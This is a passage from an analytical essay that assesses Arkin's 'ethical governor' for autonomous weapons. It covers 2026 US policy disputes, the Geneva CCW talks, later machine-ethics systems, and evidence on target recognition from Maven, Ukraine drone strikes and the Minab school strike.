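By 2026 the Pentagon's priorities had shifted towards speed. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The AI company Anthropic refused to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons, and in February the Pentagon rejected that limit. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called the decision a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

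Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, justified the company's position by saying that frontier AI was not yet reliable enough to power such weapons, though they might prove critical for national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Arkin had also made deployment depend on performance. But Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over whether a supplier may restrict its customer, and a legal check inside the weapon would not have settled that.

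On June 5 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the policy every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The update is supposed to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", a phrase the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quoted from the memorandum. Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week later, worried that a quick rewrite could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

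Definitions are part of the dispute. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for an update instead, and described the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap. The wording matters because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, so a narrower definition of autonomy would let more weapons through without it.

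The 90 days ran out in early September. The Pentagon may have replaced the directive since then, but the 2023 version is the latest known text.

Hegseth announced plans on September 30 for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants it to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027, and that creating a command of this kind requires legislation. The memo's mission statement is about building unmanned systems quickly and cheaply. It doesn't mention legal compliance, though such a short statement might leave that out anyway.

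### Geneva, November 2026

Countries at the CCW conference that ended in Geneva on November 21 agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing themselves to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference did not produce a ban or a moratorium. Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. CCW decisions need consensus, so any one country could block them.

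Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives a campaigner's account of the last night. Most states had supported a binding protocol earlier in the week, but Russia rejected the word "negotiate". By 3:30 in the morning, "elaborate" had replaced it and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that any rules from the next two years could be legally binding or optional.

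Under earlier drafts, the new instrument would mainly have clarified or codified existing law, adding new rules only where necessary. Arkin had taken a similar view of IHL in 2013, but so had Schmitt, and states that want to keep their freedom of action have their own reasons to prefer existing law. The consensus rule and the interests of the major military powers adequately explain the result without Arkin's influence.

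Arkin's prediction that a ban would be hard to achieve has held up so far in the UN talks. His claim that states could not enforce a ban is untested because they have not passed one. Neither the Geneva decision nor the last known version of the US directive requires weapons to carry an onboard legal check.

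## What did engineers build on it, and have its factual assumptions held up?

The governor's basic idea is a separate layer of software that checks what a machine is about to do. Engineers have reused it mostly in small robots and simulations, and no weapon in service is publicly known to have such a layer. Arkin's prediction that autonomous weapons were coming has held up best of his factual assumptions. Nobody has shown publicly that machines can identify lawful targets reliably in combat, or that they break the law less often than soldiers do.

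### The governor in machine ethics

Machine ethics researchers try to build machines that follow or reason about ethical rules. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) says Arkin's laboratory generally gets the credit for the first working example. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) more cautiously calls Arkin's work one of the first in-depth attempts and describes two projects from 2006. One was software that advised nurses on dilemmas such as a patient refusing an antibiotic. The other used formal logic to block actions that broke set rules, which is close to what the governor does. Arkin published the architecture in 2007, so "among the first" is the safer description.

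The clearest descendant came from Arkin's own laboratory, where Shim and Arkin (2017) adapted the governor for a small humanoid robot that monitors interactions between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. Patients often lose control of their facial muscles, so caregivers can misread them and the relationship suffers. One part of the software turns cues such as raised voices into logical statements, much as the original did with sensor data. Another applies rules from occupational therapy manuals and chooses a remark or gesture to calm the situation.

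That robot kept the two-stage structure, but it acts when people's behaviour breaks a rule instead of vetoing a machine's proposals. Its mistakes are also far less serious, since a badly timed remark is easy to forgive.

In a chapter for UNODA (2017), the UN's disarmament office, Arkin listed several other projects with a similar aim. One was the Naval Postgraduate School's software for unmanned undersea vehicles, which validates mission plans in advance and checks for violations during the mission. In tests, a vehicle had to search an area without entering off-limits regions. George Lucas, who devised the "Arkin test", co-wrote one of the project's papers, so at least one member of the team knew Arkin's work well. The task was much easier than the governor's, because a vehicle can check its position against a map without identifying anyone.

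Louise Dennis and colleagues worked on cases where every option breaks a rule. The governor can always refuse to fire, but an aircraft running out of fuel has to do something. Their system, ETHAN, receives several emergency plans, each labelled with the principles it would violate, such as "do not collide with people". It then picks the least bad plan according to a fixed ranking.

Dennis and colleagues also used model checking, which examines every state a mathematical model of a program can reach. They proved that ETHAN would choose a plan that violated a principle only if all the alternatives were worse. Arkin's laboratory had tested its prototype by running scenarios, which cannot guarantee this. But the proof covers only the choice between plans, so ETHAN could still choose badly if the labels were wrong.

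At Bristol, Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield built a layer that predicts consequences instead of checking an action against a list. Every few seconds it simulates what the robot plans to do and how nearby people and robots will move. It scores the outcomes using a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, with harm to humans counting most heavily. If the plan scores badly, the layer interrupts it and sets a new goal, such as intercepting someone who is walking towards danger. Nallur points out that the scoring is fragile because a small typing error could reverse the robot's priorities.

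Arkin's influence on these teams is less certain. He called the undersea project "similar" to the governor, but that doesn't prove that the team borrowed from him. Dennis knew about the governor by 2018, when she and Fisher described it in detail. Arkin also credited a researcher named Welsh with using a formal logic of obligations and permissions to extend the governor to new domains.

Some engineers cited the governor but rejected part of it. Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, objected that it slowed a process where speed matters, could not learn, and might block many lawful attacks. He proposed a "safety switch" that would record each target's features in a time-stamped code and use the code to trigger one of several rules. Under one rule, the weapon would track but not attack someone who had surrendered. If a code triggered two rules, the weapon would wait for another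 reading. Musandu left the judgment of military necessity, one of the hardest, to the people who deploy the weapon.

Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott narrowed the task much further in *The Humanitarian Imperative for Minimally-Just AI in Weapons* (2021). They treated Arkin's governor as the leading example of an ambitious approach that tries to decide both what a weapon may do and what it must not do. Their alternative would only look for clear signs that an attack is forbidden, such as a red cross emblem or a gesture of surrender, and call off the attack if it found one. It would not have to assess proportionality, which Nallur thought no known governor could do. It also fails more safely than Arkin's design, because if the software misses an emblem, the attack goes ahead as it would have without the software.

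Some more recent work has similar aims to the governor but may not derive from it. In 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called ASIMOV to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. The programme could eventually supply the numerical benchmarks that the Arkin test lacks, but the shared subject does not show that DARPA took the idea from Arkin. Developers of AI agents also put rule checks between a proposed action and its execution, but they could have taken the idea from computer security, where components that check every request have been used since the 1970s.

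Most of these projects share the governor's main weakness. Dennis and Fisher found that the systems they surveyed either interpreted their surroundings in very simple ways or were given the facts. Researchers made much less progress on how a machine could establish the facts of a situation than on what it should do once it has them.

### Can machines identify lawful targets?

In Arkin's simulations, the scenario supplied the governor with each target's identity and the certainty of that identification. A real weapon would have to determine both. The certainty score λ must also be accurate. For example, about 90% of the targets a weapon labels "90% certain" should be correctly identified. If only 60% are, a commander who sets a 90% threshold gets much less protection than intended.

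No military seems to have published such figures for a weapon that chooses its own targets in combat. The general evidence on machine learning is discouraging. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Yaniv Ovadia, Emily Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested many methods of estimating certainty and found that both accuracy and the certainty estimates got worse as the data differed more from the training data. They did not test weapons, and newer methods may do better, but such differences are common in war, where smoke and damage change how things look and enemies disguise them on purpose.

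The best-known military figures on target recognition are for Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system. Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) reported that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30% in snow. Those figures are old for this technology and the current system may be much better, but tanks are among the easier things to recognise.

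Kateryna Bondar, of the think tank CSIS, reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance had raised the success rate of drones in Ukraine from 10–20% to about 70–80%. That is a large improvement in hitting targets, but it is little evidence of an ability to identify them, because a person had usually chosen the target already.

A strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia shows why target recognition is not enough. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Its operators had sent it towards the station, where software trained to recognise propane tanks was to choose the final target, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The drone failed to get around a building and never reached the tanks.

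Investigators concluded that nobody was steering the drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, says the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the half-dozen or so in the group was transmitting. Ukrainian experts also read the code on the drone's unencrypted computer. All this evidence comes from Ukraine, a party to the war, though the reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones.

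Even if a drone recognised propane tanks perfectly, that would not establish whether a particular tank was a lawful target. That depends on facts such as whether an army was using the fuel, which a camera may not detect. A governor could have blocked the attack if it had been given a rule protecting gas stations or had received information that people were sheltering nearby. It could not have prevented the navigation error, because it only controls whether an attack may begin.

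In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger, thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean but not in close ground combat. He argues that a machine matches patterns and cannot judge intent. His examples do not establish that this limit is permanent, as he believes, and machines already recognise many things that people confidently predicted they never would. In 2014, for instance, Musandu dismissed an image-recognition system because it was right only 15.8% of the time across 20,000 categories. Computers that cost a few hundred dollars now guide drones by sight. The assumption is plausible for warships and tanks in open country, but unproven for the crowded places where civilians most need protection.

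### Do machines break the law less often than soldiers?

Arkin's main figures on human behaviour came from the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team, which surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq in 2006. Most of the survey dealt with mental health, but it also included questions about battlefield ethics.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
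| Agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 55% | 40% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |

About 10% admitted to mistreating noncombatants by unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone or damaging property. Those who reported a lot of anger were roughly twice as likely to have done so.

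The survey supports Arkin's doubts about whether soldiers obey the law, and the result on anger fits his view that emotion contributes to violations. But the survey measured attitudes and admitted misconduct, not how often soldiers unlawfully killed people or mistook civilians for fighters. The real rate of mistreatment could be higher, because some people will not admit to it in a survey.

A robot would not kick a prisoner out of anger, but it might make mistakes that a soldier would not. The survey covered only people, so it cannot show which effect is larger. It also came from a counterinsurgency, where fighters hid among civilians. Arkin had wars between states in mind, and even good data on robots in those wars would have to be compared with data on soldiers in the same kind of war.

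Ramos made his own worst mistake in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan, and anger did not cause it. His snipers and machine-gun team both reported enemy movement, and intercepted radio messages suggested that the enemy was close. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong position and wounded two fellow Rangers. Ramos accepts that AI might have caught the error by comparing sensor feeds, one of the advantages Arkin claimed for robots. He concludes that the machine should advise and a person should decide, and his case supports that arrangement at least as well as it supports Arkin's.

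No public study seems to have given soldiers and autonomous weapons the same combat situations and compared how often each breaks the law. The Maven figures come closest, and they show people doing better, but identifying a tank is only one part of obeying the law. A fair test would also have to include cases where holding fire was the right answer. It would have to count the lawful attacks each side failed to make, because otherwise a robot that never fired would get a perfect score.

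### Bad data and the Minab school

The governor's decisions depend on the accuracy of the facts it receives, and a US strike in 2026 showed how wrong such facts can be. On February 28, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, though other counts differ.

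People chose the target and launched the missiles, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon. US forces were using Maven, made by Palantir, to help find and process targets.

The evidence does not fully support Erfan's headline, and how much AI contributed remains uncertain. Erfan was relaying a Bloomberg investigation, in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts as well as over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon began an investigation in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, and had not released its findings by November 26, according to Newsweek.

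A governor might have made no difference. If its database had listed the building as a military site, no rule protecting schools would have applied, and the software could have approved the attack with a high certainty score. With an up-to-date list of schools, the same rule could have stopped it. Arkin expected machines to combine more information than a person could before firing, but combining several sources that repeat the same outdated information only makes the mistake look more certain. The case doesn't show that soldiers working without AI would have done better, since they could have relied on the same outdated files.

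### The weapons arrived before the controls

Weapons with some autonomy were in service long before the governor. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, for example, can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself. In 2017 Arkin cited a count of at least 30 countries that had, or were developing, weapons that people supervise without directing each shot. The key prediction was that armies would go further and let machines choose human targets.

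Autonomous drones have probably killed people without human direction. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist that his drones killed Russian soldiers this way in a 2024 trial, according to AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. There was no video link, and he said of the setting, "Everything it sees will be killed." Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) reports ten drones and at least two deaths. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the report as unconfirmed. Kokhanovskyy says his company has not repeated the trial.

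By Kokhanovskyy's account, being inside the kill zone was enough to make someone a target in the trial, which Arkin's design never allowed. Whoever decided that no civilians would be there had to make any legal judgment beforehand.

Such weapons are still far from standard. Meduza reports that armies have used machine vision on a large scale only for the last stage of an attack, after an operator has picked the target. Ukraine says Russia has been testing in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026 with drones that pick their own targets, and Ukraine is running its own tests in Crimea.

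Arkin also seems to have been right about one cause of the demand for autonomous weapons. In 2017 he cited, besides the speed of combat, the need for robots to keep working when communications failed. This need is clear in Ukraine, where jamming can cut a drone off from its pilot, while a drone that needs no radio link can carry on. This supports the prediction that armies would want autonomous weapons, but not the stronger claim that the weapons were inevitable.

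Arkin was much less confident about the controls. In November 2017 he wrote that ethical software was in the "very early stages of basic research" and that its use in battle was "likely a decade or two away". His forecast, which points to roughly 2027 to 2037, has not yet been proved wrong. But he had urged researchers to hurry so that the controls would be ready when the weapons were, and the first reported killings came only seven years after the forecast.

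Military secrecy makes it impossible to rule out a governor in some classified system. Computing power is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since checking a few dozen rules takes far less of it than recognising objects in video. Supplying the facts that the rules need is harder, and an army has little reason to try if it is content to attack whatever the drone recognises. Ukrainian experts who examined the code from Zaporizhzhia described the kinds of target the drone was trained to attack, but the published accounts of their findings do not mention anything it was programmed to avoid.
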